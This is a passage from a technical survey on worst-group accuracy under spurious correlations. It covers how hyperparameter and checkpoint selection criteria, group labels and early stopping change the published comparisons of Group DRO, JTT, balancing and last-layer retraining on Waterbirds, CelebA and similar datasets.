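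Marchenko and Somov also repeatedly split each test set into random halves and checked whether differences between prompts that were statistically detectable on one half were also detectable, in the same direction, on the other. On CivilComments, this was true of only 60% of the differences in WGA, compared with 89% for the mean over the identities. Averaging the worst quarter of the groups raised the figure to 69%. Smoother versions of the minimum reached 87% to 89%, but they ranked the prompts almost exactly as the mean did, so they added little information about the weakest groups.

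Four optimised prompts, two on MultiNLI and the two on Amharic, significantly improved accuracy on the group that was initially worst. None of these gains appeared when Marchenko and Somov ran the prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B. On GPT-4o-mini, both MultiNLI prompts significantly lowered accuracy on the same genre. Sampling noise could explain a smaller gain on a second model but not a significant loss, so these prompts had probably adapted to Gemma's particular errors.

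## Choosing hyperparameters by a stated criterion

Every training method has hyperparameters, settings chosen before training starts, such as the learning rate, the penalty on large weights and, for JTT, the extra weight on misclassified examples. Researchers usually try many combinations of settings and report the result of one. How they choose that combination can change the published WGA more than the choice of method does.

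### From many runs to one result

A comparison normally follows the same steps for each method:

1. Train the method with many combinations of hyperparameters, which gives a set of candidate runs.
2. Calculate the selection criterion for each run on the validation data.
3. Keep the run with the highest value.
4. Measure that run on the test data and report the result.

If $V(r)$ is the selection criterion for run $r$ and $T(r)$ is the accuracy reported on the test data, the published figure is

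$$T(r^*),\qquad r^*=\arg\max_r V(r)$$

and selection has cost the method $\max_r T(r)-T(r^*)$. $V$ and $T$ can be different kinds of accuracy. A paper may report WGA for a run that had the best average.

Suppose each of three methods has two candidate runs on Waterbirds. The figures are invented, and test accuracies equal validation accuracies, so noise has no effect. The sample average weights each group by its share of the training set.

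| Run | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | Sample average | AGA | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 97 | 80 | 70 | 93 | 95.2 | 85 | 70 |
| A2 | 95 | 78 | 68 | 91 | 93.2 | 83 | 68 |
| B1 | 99 | 78 | 56 | 95 | 96.8 | 82 | 56 |
| B2 | 95 | 86 | 76 | 91 | 93.6 | 87 | 76 |
| C1 | 98 | 92 | 64 | 98 | 97.4 | 88 | 64 |
| C2 | 86 | 84 | 82 | 84 | 85.4 | 84 | 82 |

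If the researcher always reports WGA, each selection criterion produces a different winner:

| Selection criterion | Runs chosen | WGA of A | WGA of B | WGA of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample-average accuracy | A1, B1, C1 | 70 | 56 | 64 | A |
| AGA | A1, B2, C1 | 70 | 76 | 64 | B |
| WGA | A1, B2, C2 | 70 | 76 | 82 | C |

Method A ranks first when runs are selected by the sample average because its two runs are nearly alike, so a poor choice between them makes little difference. Methods B and C both have better runs, but the sample average does not select them. The ranking also depends on which measure is reported. When runs are selected by worst-group accuracy, method C has the highest worst-group accuracy of the three methods but the lowest average-group accuracy.

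### Simple balancing against specialised methods

Idrissi and colleagues found the same thing in experiments published in 2021. They compared ERM, JTT and Group DRO with four simple ways of balancing the data: subsampling or reweighting, applied either to classes or to groups. For each method, they tried 50 random hyperparameter combinations on each of four datasets (CelebA, Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CivilComments) and ran every combination five times. They selected by validation WGA, then repeated the selection by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. The last column below is the previous column minus the drops they report.

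| Method | Group labels in training | Hyperparameters tuned | Mean test WGA, selected by WGA | Mean test WGA, selected by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Yes | 5 | 80.5 | 65.6 |
| Subsampling groups | Yes | 4 | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Reweighting groups | Yes | 4 | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Reweighting classes | No | 4 | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| JTT | No | 6 | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| ERM | No | 4 | 73.5 | 57.9 |
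| Subsampling classes | No | 4 | 69.6 | 45.2 |

When hyperparameters are selected by worst-group accuracy, Group DRO leads, but only because of MultiNLI, where it reached 78.0% and the next best method reached 69.6%. Its mean over the other three datasets is 81.3%, the same as for reweighting groups and slightly below the 82.2% for subsampling them. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that full balancing is excessive for MultiNLI. Few of its sentence pairs contain negation words, so balancing gives up a lot of data to remove a mild correlation.

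With selection by average accuracy, subsampling groups overtakes Group DRO, and JTT drops from just above ERM to 3.5 points below it.

Idrissi and colleagues concluded that group labels matter more for selection than for training. Without group labels in training, the best mean WGA fell by 4.3 points, from 80.5% to 76.2%. Without them in the validation set, every method lost between 10.4 and 24.4 points. However, the second comparison replaced WGA with average accuracy, only one of several criteria that work without group labels, so the loss could come from the missing labels or from a poor substitute for WGA.

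### The cost of selecting without group labels

Yang and colleagues tested a range of substitutes in SubpopBench. For each trained model, they selected the checkpoint that scored best on a validation criterion and measured how far its test WGA fell below the highest test WGA of any checkpoint from the same run. On six datasets they chose as representative, the mean shortfall was 1.8 points when selecting by worst-class accuracy, 2.7 by balanced accuracy (the mean of the class accuracies) and 15.0 by overall accuracy. Over all 12 datasets, the mean shortfalls were 2.4, 3.4 and 10.2 points, respectively.

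The next table lists the loss on each dataset and a measure of class balance that is 1 when all classes are equally common.

| Dataset | Class balance | Worst-class accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.47 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 30.9 |
| MIMICNotes (hospital notes) | 0.45 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 19.9 |
| CelebA | 0.61 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 18.6 |
| CivilComments | 0.67 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 13.7 |
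| CXRMultisite (chest X-rays from two sources) | 0.12 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 8.2 |
| Waterbirds | 0.78 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| NICO++ (objects in six contexts) | 0.98 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 0.97 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| Living17 (animals) | 1.00 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| MultiNLI | 0.99 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.99 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| ImageNetBG | 1.00 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

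Overall accuracy is a poor criterion mainly where the classes are unequal. The mean loss from using it is 16.4 points on the six datasets with a class balance below 0.8 and 3.9 points on the other six. When one class is rare, a model can do poorly on it and still have a high overall accuracy, and the worst group usually belongs to that class. The losses also vary widely between models. On CheXpert, the mean loss is 30.9 points, with a standard deviation of 24.9.

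Yang and colleagues found the best checkpoint by looking at the test set, so these figures measure distance from an ideal that no real selection could reach. They also cover only the choice between checkpoints of one run. When Yang and colleagues compared criteria for whole experiments, including the choice of hyperparameters, selecting by worst-class accuracy, which needs no group labels, gave a test WGA less than 2 points lower on average than selecting by validation WGA. Much of the loss that Idrissi and colleagues found therefore probably came from using average accuracy as the substitute for validation WGA.

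### Why worst-class accuracy can stand in for WGA

The accuracy on a class is a weighted mean of the accuracies on its groups:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_y=\sum_a s_{a\mid y}\,\mathrm{Acc}_{(y,a)}$$

Here $s_{a\mid y}$ is the share of class $y$ in the validation data that has attribute value $a$. Worst-class accuracy is therefore never below WGA, and a one-point drop in a weak group's accuracy lowers the accuracy of its class by $s_{a\mid y}$ points.

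In the Waterbirds validation and test sets, each group makes up half of its class, so low accuracy on one group clearly lowers the accuracy of its class. The mean of the two class accuracies equals average-group accuracy (AGA) on these data.

In CelebA, only 182 of the 3,056 blond people in the validation set are men, so a 10-point drop in accuracy on blond men lowers accuracy on the blond class by only 0.6 points. Worst-class accuracy is still useful there because accuracies on the groups within a class tend to rise and fall together. If a model predicts "blond" too rarely, it misses blond women as well as blond men, and a run that corrects this improves accuracy on both. Seo and Han's experiments showed how much a single threshold can improve worst-group accuracy on CelebA.

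The substitute fails when the weak groups are small shares of their classes and the rest of the class does not share their errors. The six invented runs show this if their worst-class accuracy comes from two different validation sets:

| Validation set | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | C1 | C2 | Runs chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds equally common in each class | 81.5 | 79.5 | 75.5 | 83.5 | 81.0 | 83.0 | A1, B2, C2 |
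| Backgrounds in the training proportions | 91.8 | 89.8 | 93.0 | 90.2 | 96.3 | 83.9 | A1, B1, C1 |

Worst-class accuracy selects the same three runs as WGA when backgrounds are equally represented. With the training proportions, it selects the same three as the sample average, which gives method C a WGA of 64% instead of the 82% it could have had. Run C1 classifies 98% of waterbirds on water correctly, and these make up 95% of the class, so its 64% accuracy on waterbirds on land barely lowers its accuracy on the class.

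CXRMultisite resembles this case. Yang and colleagues built it so that 90% of the patients with pneumonia come from one X-ray collection and 90% of the healthy patients from another. A network that recognises the collection can therefore classify most patients in each class correctly. They split the data at random, so the validation set has the same mix as the training set. Selecting by worst-class accuracy lost 6.9 points here, not much less than the 8.2 points lost by selecting by overall accuracy.

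An evaluator who knows only the class labels can't tell which of these situations applies. The good result on Waterbirds also depends on group information, since someone had to know the backgrounds to make them equally common in the validation set.

### Group labels hidden in the tuning

Published methods often rely on group information in less visible ways. All but one of the correction methods that Delzer and Bender compare openly require group labels, but other methods are listed in tables as "without group labels". Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) object in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* that such methods still use these labels to choose hyperparameters and to decide when to stop training.

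JTT is a good test of the objection because it lost almost 20 points when Idrissi and colleagues used attribute labels for neither training nor selection. SubpopBench includes a setting with no attribute labels at all, in which models are selected by worst-class accuracy. In that setting, Yang and colleagues report a mean WGA over the 12 datasets of 60.1% for JTT and 59.9% for ERM. JTT was well behind ERM on CelebA (48.3% against 57.6%) and CivilComments (51.0% against 63.2%). Retraining the last layer on class-balanced data, a much simpler method, averaged 66.1%. Most of JTT's published advantage over ERM therefore seems to depend on having group labels at some stage.

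Tsirigotis and colleagues also object that many of these methods assume every combination of class and attribute occurs in the training data. Reweighting, for example, cannot help a group with no examples. They tested this on photographs of a robotic arm holding coloured objects. The task was to recognise the object's shape, and the training set contained every shape and every colour but only some of the combinations. Existing debiasing methods did no better than ERM on the missing combinations.

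### Estimating the groups instead

If the groups are unlabelled, a researcher can estimate them and calculate WGA on the estimates. Bardenhagen, Tifrea and Yang proposed an early version of this in *Boosting subgroup performance without any group annotations*. They train a deliberately biased model for one epoch (a full pass through the data), using the hyperparameters that give the highest average accuracy. The validation examples that this model gets wrong stand in for the minority groups. They repeat this with several biased models and use the mean of the resulting worst-group accuracies as the selection criterion. On CelebA and a dataset of coloured digits, this mean correlated well with WGA on the true groups.

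A criterion based on a biased model's errors is weakened by errors unrelated to the spurious attribute. The error set will contain blurred, unusual and wrongly labelled images from the majority groups, and the criterion favours runs that happen to get those right.

Tsirigotis and colleagues get their estimate from self-supervised learning, in which a network learns features from images without labels. They then train a linear classifier on those features to predict the class. They expect such a simple classifier to rely on the spurious attribute, and they use its predictions in place of the missing attribute labels in both training and validation.

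For training, Tsirigotis and colleagues use logit adjustment. With known attributes, this adds $\log \hat p(y\mid a)$ to the score of each class $y$ during training, where $\hat p(y\mid a)$ is the share of class $y$ among training examples with attribute value $a$, and leaves the term out at test time. In Waterbirds, 85% of the training images with a water background show waterbirds. The added term already accounts for this correlation, so the network has to learn the rest from the bird. They prove that, for a sufficiently flexible model, training this way maximises a lower bound on AGA. Using estimated attributes instead of true ones, their method matched or beat methods that use attribute labels for validation. It was also the only one to improve consistently on ERM in the robot-arm task.

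More recent papers mostly adopt one of these substitutes. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) tries average, worst-class and worst-group accuracy as criteria, and uses worst-class accuracy where there are no group labels. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) uses WGA to tune the group-based methods it compares, with the true groups if they are known and estimated groups otherwise. Selection does not always matter. For one hyperparameter of the second paper's own method, six settings gave a validation WGA between 70.37% and 70.44% on a standard census dataset, and each figure had a spread of more than a point.

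*Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) used a label-free rule to set a coefficient in the training objective, and in each of five runs the rule led to the same choice as taking the lowest validation loss. Compared with matched runs of continued training, average accuracy rose by 2.1 points and WGA fell by 12.6 points (interval 3.7 to 21.6). The paper argues that selecting for the worst group requires either group labels or a proxy that someone has justified. The evidence from CelebA and CXRMultisite supports this, since the same proxy was a far better criterion than overall accuracy on one dataset and only slightly better on the other.

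### How many labelled examples selection needs

Labelling the groups in a small validation set may be easier than justifying a proxy. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, tested how small this set can be. Their method, SELF, adjusts only the last layer of an ERM network, using a few held-out examples on which the network disagrees most with an earlier checkpoint. SELF uses group labels only to choose hyperparameters. LaBonte and colleagues normally used half of the validation set for this, then as little as 1% of that half, which left 6 labelled images for Waterbirds and 99 for CelebA. WGA held up well, and better than DFR's when DFR had equally few labelled examples for retraining.

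Six images are too few to measure accuracy on four groups, and 99 images drawn at random from CelebA's validation set would include about one blond man, so the labels can hardly have identified the best setting. More likely, most of the settings were good. For the version of SELF that performed best overall, LaBonte and colleagues searched over three learning rates, three numbers of held-out examples and three earlier checkpoints, and all 27 combinations start from the same trained network. The result is encouraging for methods of this kind, but it does not show that so few labels are enough for a method whose runs differ by 20 points.

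Simulations in *Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) suggest that whether tuning by worst-group loss helps the worst group depends on the amount of data. They fitted curves to data with overlapping groups, arranged so that reducing the total loss conflicts with reducing the loss on the smallest group. With 26,000 training points, tuning by worst-group loss improved performance on the worst group. With 260, it was unreliable, and for one randomised method it gave a higher worst-group loss than tuning by total loss. *Shaky Prepend* recommends tuning for the measure that matters in the application when there is plenty of validation data, and says that total loss is often safer when there is little. Going by the results from SubpopBench, balanced accuracy would be a better fallback than overall accuracy when class sizes are as unequal as in CheXpert.

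A researcher can also avoid selecting hyperparameters. LaBonte and colleagues retrained the last layer on class-balanced held-out data with fixed hyperparameters and no group labels. WGA was 92.6% on Waterbirds and 80.4% on CivilComments, close to their version of DFR (92.4% and 81.8%), but only 73.7% on CelebA, where DFR reached 87.0%. The equal split of backgrounds in the validation set again raises the Waterbirds figure. When they held out 5% of the training images instead, WGA was 72.4%, no better than class-balanced ERM.

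### Selection with more groups and classes

Most of this evidence comes from datasets with two classes and four groups. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, added two larger ones. SpuCoAnimals has two kinds of bird and two kinds of dog, each mostly photographed against its own type of background. SpuCoSun has four kinds of scene, each with a typical object added by an image generator, such as sports equipment in recreational scenes. Joshi and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models with ERM and eight debiasing methods. For each method, they tried 16 random hyperparameter combinations, reran the three with the highest validation WGA, using three seeds for each, and reported the best.

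| Dataset | Classes | Groups | WGA of ERM | Highest WGA of any method | Average accuracy minus WGA, mean of the eight debiasing methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2 | 4 | 78.7 | 91.0 | 3.4 |
| Waterbirds | 2 | 4 | 80.1 | 91.6 | 6.9 |
| UrbanCars | 2 | 8 | 56.8 | 84.3 | 12.7 |
| SpuCoAnimals | 4 | 8 | 39.0 | 70.1 | 13.0 |
| SpuCoSun | 4 | 16 | 29.3 | 69.9 | 15.1 |

The average accuracy here weights each group by its share of the training data. (Joshi and colleagues list the same two accuracies for group balancing on both of the new datasets, 69.9% and 79.1%, so one pair may be a copying error.)

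The gap grows with the number of groups. Joshi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difficulty of finding one set of hyperparameters that suits many weak groups. Noise makes selection harder still, because the SpuCoSun validation set has only about 100 images per group. A group accuracy of 70% therefore has a standard error of 4.6 points, and the selection criterion is the lowest of 16 such accuracies. Part of the gap is also an artefact of taking a minimum over noisy accuracies. With about 250 test images per group, noise alone could lower the measured WGA by up to five points. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of groups.

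Joshi and colleagues show that tuning matters more on the larger datasets. On every dataset, the worst hyperparameter combination within the recommended ranges reached at most 30% of the worst-group accuracy of the best one, and the difference was greater on UrbanCars and the two new datasets. An earlier study had reported poor results on UrbanCars for all methods and concluded that suppressing one spurious attribute tends to strengthen reliance on another. Joshi and colleagues tried 16 combinations per method and improved on those results by 23% on average and by up to 37%, so the earlier results were partly due to poor tuning rather than to limits of the methods.

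Their results also agree with those of Idrissi and colleagues on simple balancing. Sampling the groups equally gave higher worst-group accuracy than Group DRO on four of the five datasets, with CelebA as the exception.

Tuning takes especially heavy computation for methods such as JTT that first guess the groups and then train a second model on the guesses. Joshi and colleagues put it at about 100 times the computation needed to tune other methods, because every combination of hyperparameters requires both stages. To reduce this, they propose training the second model only for the best guesses, chosen by how accurately the first stage separates majority from minority examples on a validation set, which must still have group labels. This accuracy correlated with the final WGA, though less strongly for one of the methods.

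### Rules for a fair comparison

Methods being compared should have the same tuning budget. Suppose a method's worst-group accuracy is roughly normally distributed across hyperparameter settings, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of four random settings is then, on average, about 5 points above the method's mean, and the best of 50 is about 11 points above it. A new method tuned with 50 trials would therefore beat an equally good baseline tuned with four trials by about 6 points. Idrissi and colleagues gave every method 50 trials, and Yang and colleagues gave every method 16.

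Giving JTT and ERM the same number of trials does not treat them quite equally, because JTT has six hyperparameters to cover and ERM has four. Methods also differ in how much they depend on finding the right setting. When Idrissi and colleagues reweighted the classes of CivilComments, the five best of the 50 settings had test WGAs from 68.3% down to 52.6%. A random ten of those 50 settings would have had a one-in-five chance of including the best. It also helps to check whether the chosen value lies at the edge of the range the researchers tried, since a better one may lie outside it.

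Methods should also have equal access to labels and data, or researchers should state the difference. This includes group labels used for training, retraining a layer or selection. Extra images alone can raise WGA. When LaBonte and colleagues added half of the Waterbirds validation set, about 600 images, to the training data of class-balanced ERM, its WGA rose from 72.6% to 81.9%. DFR retrains on such images, so part of its gain over an ERM model that never saw them comes from the data rather than the method. If some methods in a table select by WGA and others by worst-class accuracy, a reader can't tell whether differences in results come from the methods or the criteria.

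Finally, researchers should report results under more than one selection criterion. *GRIT* (2025) uses two, the lowest validation accuracy among eight groups and a weighted average of all eight accuracies. Both use the same balanced validation examples, so a difference in the results can only come from the criterion. *GRIT* also keeps tuning separate from the final measurement. It compares all settings on three seeds, runs the best three settings on two more, and selects the setting with the best mean over the five seeds. It then reports results from ten new seeds.

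If a method leads under both criteria, its lead doesn't depend on the choice of criterion. If the ranking changes, as it did for Group DRO and subsampling, the winner has to be reported with the criterion used, and a user should go by the criterion they can compute from the available validation labels.

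## Deciding when to stop training

A training run can save a checkpoint after every epoch, and accuracy peaks at different epochs for different groups. Choosing a checkpoint is therefore another selection problem, like choosing hyperparameters, with up to several hundred candidates from one run.

### What each group gains during a run

ERM learns the majority groups first. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ERM on Waterbirds after one epoch, its average test accuracy on the training mix was 93.8%, but its worst-group accuracy was only 6.7%. After 300 epochs, the figures were 97.3% and 60.0%. The extra training added 3.5 points to average accuracy and 53.3 points to worst-group accuracy.

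*Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022) lists the accuracies in between for a network trained by ERM on 70% of the Waterbirds training images. The last column is for a second training stage, described below.

| Epoch | Average accuracy, validation | WGA, validation | Test WGA after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.3 | 5 | 85.2 |
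| 1 | 94.0 | 13.5 | 85.5 |
| 5 | 96.4 | 32.3 | 87.1 |
| 10 | 96.7 | 40.6 | 88.0 |
| 20 | 97.3 | 54.9 | 89.5 |
| 50 | 97.4 | 55.0 | 89.7 |
| 100 | 97.2 | 57.1 | 89.2 |
| 131 | 97.6 | 55.6 | 89.6 |
| 150 | 97.2 | 60.2 | 89.4 |
| 200 | 97.5 | 52.6 | 88.2 |
| 250 | 97.2 | 59.4 | 87.7 |

(The first WGA appears in print as 0.05, which must be a fraction, because one image in a group of 133 is already 0.75%.)

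Average accuracy barely changes after epoch 10, while WGA rises by up to 20 more points. Someone tracking only the average could stop at epoch 10 without noticing that they had missed this improvement. From epoch 20, WGA fluctuates between 52.6% and 60.2%, a difference of ten images. Average accuracy peaks at epoch 131 and WGA at epoch 150, but the two checkpoints differ in WGA by only six images, so epoch 150 may not be better.

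By the end of ERM training, the network had memorised the rare images. It classified every training image correctly in all four groups. On the 30% of images that Nguyen and colleagues had held out, it got 99.6% of landbirds on land right, 90.8% of waterbirds on water, 76.7% of landbirds on water and 44.4% of waterbirds on land. The last figure is imprecise because it is 8 images out of 18, but it agrees with the low validation WGA.

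Fitting the rare training images more closely may do little to improve accuracy on new ones. In the CelebA experiment of Nguyen and colleagues, the ERM network correctly classified 46.3% of blond men in training and 35.5% on held-out images. Sagawa and colleagues trained on CelebA for 50 epochs and reached 99.9% on the worst group in training, but only 41.1% on the test set. The two runs differ in other ways besides length, but worst-group training accuracy was more than twice as high in the second, while accuracy on new images was only about six points higher.

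### Why the best checkpoints differ

If training gives the minority groups extra weight, WGA often peaks early and then falls. Suppose a Waterbirds run samples the four groups equally often, and an epoch consists of 4,795 draws. After three epochs, the network has seen each waterbird on land about 64 times, but more than a third of the landbirds on land have not come up once. The best group-reweighted run that Idrissi and colleagues found on Waterbirds stopped at about this point. They note that reweighting with early stopping resembles subsampling, since the network has seen only part of the majority groups. (They calculate that a CelebA run sees 44% of the majority examples in three epochs. Their formula seems to give that share after one epoch, and about 83% after three.)

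With more training, the network fits the 56 waterbirds on land one by one. Their loss falls almost to zero, so even a large weight on it has little effect. Most of the remaining loss comes from majority images, for which the background is a useful cue. The network can then start to rely more on the background, which lowers its accuracy on *new* waterbirds on land.

The next table shows an invented run of this kind. All accuracies are on validation images except those in the second column.

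| Epoch | Waterbirds on land, training | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | Sample average | AGA | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 84 | 80 | 78 | 82 | 83.3 | 81.0 | 78 |
| 3 | 92 | 88 | 87 | 85 | 86 | 87.5 | 86.5 | **85** |
| 10 | 99 | 95 | 90 | 80 | 93 | 94.2 | **89.5** | 80 |
| 50 | 100 | 98 | 86 | 70 | 95 | 96.6 | 87.3 | 70 |
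| 200 | 100 | 99 | 80 | 60 | 96 | **97.2** | 83.8 | 60 |

Choosing the stopping point by worst-group accuracy (WGA) gives epoch 3, by average-group accuracy (AGA) epoch 10, and by the sample average, which weights groups by their share of the training data, epoch 200. Between epochs 3 and 10, accuracy on waterbirds on land falls by 5 points while accuracy on the other groups rises by 7, 3 and 7, so WGA falls and AGA rises. After epoch 10, accuracy on both minority groups falls by more than it rises on the majority groups, and only the sample average still improves.

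Idrissi and colleagues reproduced the decline in a small simulation. Each example had one feature that determined the label almost perfectly, one spurious feature that was easier to learn, and 1,200 features of pure noise, which allow a model to memorise single examples. Reweighting the groups produced a good classifier at first, but test WGA fell as training continued. Subsampling also produced a good classifier and did not need careful stopping.

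Starting from a pretrained network does not prevent the decline. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) fine-tuned pretrained models and balanced the classes either by upsampling, which draws minority-class examples more often, or by upweighting, which gives their loss more weight. On CelebA and CivilComments, both methods led to what it calls a "catastrophic collapse" of test WGA during training. The suggested cause is overfitting to the minority group within the minority class, such as blond men in CelebA. Hill and colleagues found in 2025 that balancing the *groups* by either method also caused a collapse on both datasets, and upweighting caused one on MultiNLI as well.

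ERM improves steadily on Waterbirds, but *The Group Robustness is in the Details* cites an earlier finding that ERM's WGA falls sharply with longer training on CelebA and CivilComments.

### How much of Group DRO's advantage came from regularisation

The experiments that made Group DRO well known show how strongly a comparison can depend on the length of training. Sagawa and colleagues compared Group DRO with ERM under standard training to convergence, with a much stronger penalty on large weights, and with early stopping after a short, fixed run (one epoch for images, three for text). In a final comparison, they searched over penalties and stopping epochs (and, for Group DRO, an adjustment for group size) and kept the checkpoint with the best validation WGA.

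| Dataset | Training | Average, ERM | Average, Group DRO | WGA, ERM | WGA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| | Strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| | Fixed short run | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| | Best by validation WGA | 97.0 | 93.5 | 63.7 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | Standard | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| | Strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
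| | Fixed short run | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| | Best by validation WGA | 94.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| | Fixed short run | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |
| | Best by validation WGA | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 77.7 |

Under standard training, where both methods fitted nearly every training example, Group DRO had no advantage on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, however, it gained 16.9 points, far more than the test set's sampling error. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that Group DRO brought no improvement in this setting, but their own Waterbirds result contradicts this. Two networks that fit all the training images can evidently still differ in accuracy on new ones.

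Group DRO's lead over ERM on Waterbirds grows to 79.3 points when both methods train for a fixed single epoch, mostly because ERM gets worse. Compared with standard training, ERM falls by 53.3 points and Group DRO rises by 9.1. One epoch works well for Group DRO but is much too short for ERM. The lead is 27.7 points when each method uses its own best settings.

Later work further narrowed the gap between ERM and Group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues tuned ERM to a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, against 87.1% and 86.9% for Group DRO. Group DRO kept a lead of about ten points only on MultiNLI. The earlier ERM figures of 6.7% and 60.0% are therefore poor baselines for a new method, although papers still quote ERM results close to 60.0%.

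Regularisation also helped some groups more than others. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, Group DRO's accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. With $C=2$, the value that gave the best validation WGA, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so training puts more weight on the smaller group. WGA rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. At $C=4$ the adjustment was too strong and hurt performance on the larger groups.

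#### Larger networks under reweighting

A larger network also has more capacity to memorise. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained models of different sizes with the groups reweighted. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a test WGA of 74.4%. As the width increased, training error went to zero and WGA fell below 40%, although average accuracy improved. On Waterbirds, they varied the number of random features in a linear classifier. The best WGA, 73.4%, came from a model with 90 features that still misclassified 17.7% of its worst training group. No model that fitted all the training data exceeded a WGA of 57.6%.

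The proposed explanation is that training favours solutions that require less memorisation. A model that relies on the background has to memorise only the few birds with mismatched backgrounds, whereas one that relies on the bird has to memorise every image in which the bird itself is hard to classify, and there may be more of those. A small model can't memorise the exceptions, and reweighting increases the loss from errors on them, so it has to use the bird. In simulations, removing the spurious feature or making the groups equally large eliminated the harm from larger models.

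### Methods that tolerate long training

Balancing by subsampling removes the correlation from the training data, so using the background no longer reduces how much a model has to memorise. Idrissi and colleagues measured how much each method depends on regularisation by repeating their selection using only runs with a weak weight penalty and no early stopping. The third column below shows the results after subtracting the drops they report. The last column shows the mean stopping epoch of the five best Waterbirds runs.

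| Method | Mean WGA, fully tuned | Mean WGA, weak penalty and no early stopping | Stopping epoch on Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 70.2 | 23 |
| Subsampling groups | 78.8 | 77.3 | 192 |
| Reweighting groups | 78.4 | 66.4 | 89 |
| Reweighting classes | 76.2 | 69.7 | 130 |
| JTT | 74.1 | 64.2 | 188 |
| ERM | 73.5 | 64.1 | 208 |
| Subsampling classes | 69.6 | 61.1 | 239 |

Without either kind of regularisation, subsampling the groups loses 1.5 points and moves from second place to first, seven points ahead of Group DRO. Every other method loses between 6.5 and 12 points. Because the test removes both kinds at once, the losses may not be due to the lack of early stopping alone. But the training curves fit the same pattern, since reweighting and Group DRO peak early and then decline, while subsampling the groups stays stable.

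When a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, logistic regression without regularisation converges to the boundary with the widest margin. Only the examples nearest that boundary determine it, so giving examples different positive weights doesn't change the boundary that training eventually reaches, although removing examples can.

Part of the stability may come from how Idrissi and colleagues count epochs. An epoch of subsampled Waterbirds has only 224 images, so 360 epochs amount to about 17 passes through the full training set. In 360 full epochs with reweighting, each image of a waterbird on land would appear about 7,700 times, compared with 360 times under subsampling. Comparing the methods after equal numbers of updates would be fairer and might favour subsampling less.

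#### Restricting Group DRO to the last layer

Nguyen and colleagues found a way to keep more of the data. When they trained a whole network by Group DRO on Waterbirds, validation WGA became unstable after about 100 epochs, while worst-group training accuracy stayed close to 100%. Their method, CROIS, limits what Group DRO can memorise:

1. Train a network by ERM on one part of the training data, without group labels.
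2. Keep the checkpoint with the best average validation accuracy.
3. Retrain only the last layer by Group DRO on the other part, with group labels.
4. Keep the version with the best validation WGA.

When 30% of the training data was held out for the third step, test WGA was 89.6% on Waterbirds and 90.6% on CelebA. Fine-tuning the full network with Group DRO on the same 30% gave 79.8% and 78.3%. Retraining the last layer on images the network had already seen gave only 75.2% and 69.2%, so the separate data is essential. The reason may be that a network's features for images it has memorised differ from its features for new ones.

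With CROIS, the stopping point of the first stage has little effect on the final WGA. In the table of epochs above, the ERM network's WGA ranges from 5% to 60%, but after retraining it is always between 85.2% and 89.7%. CROIS still needs group labels to decide when to stop, because its fourth step uses validation WGA. It also lowers average accuracy on Waterbirds from 96.9% with ERM to 90.8%.

### Stopping with and without group labels

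Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, measured how much early stopping with true group labels adds to their method, GIC, which needs no group labels for training. GIC infers the spurious attribute by comparing the training set with a second dataset in which the groups have different proportions, then passes the inferred groups to an existing debiasing method. One of these methods, selective mixup, blends pairs of examples that share a class but differ in the attribute, or share the attribute but differ in class. The table gives test WGA without early stopping and with stopping at the best validation WGA on the true groups.

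| Debiasing method | Waterbirds, no early stopping | Waterbirds, labelled stopping | CelebA, no early stopping | CelebA, labelled stopping |
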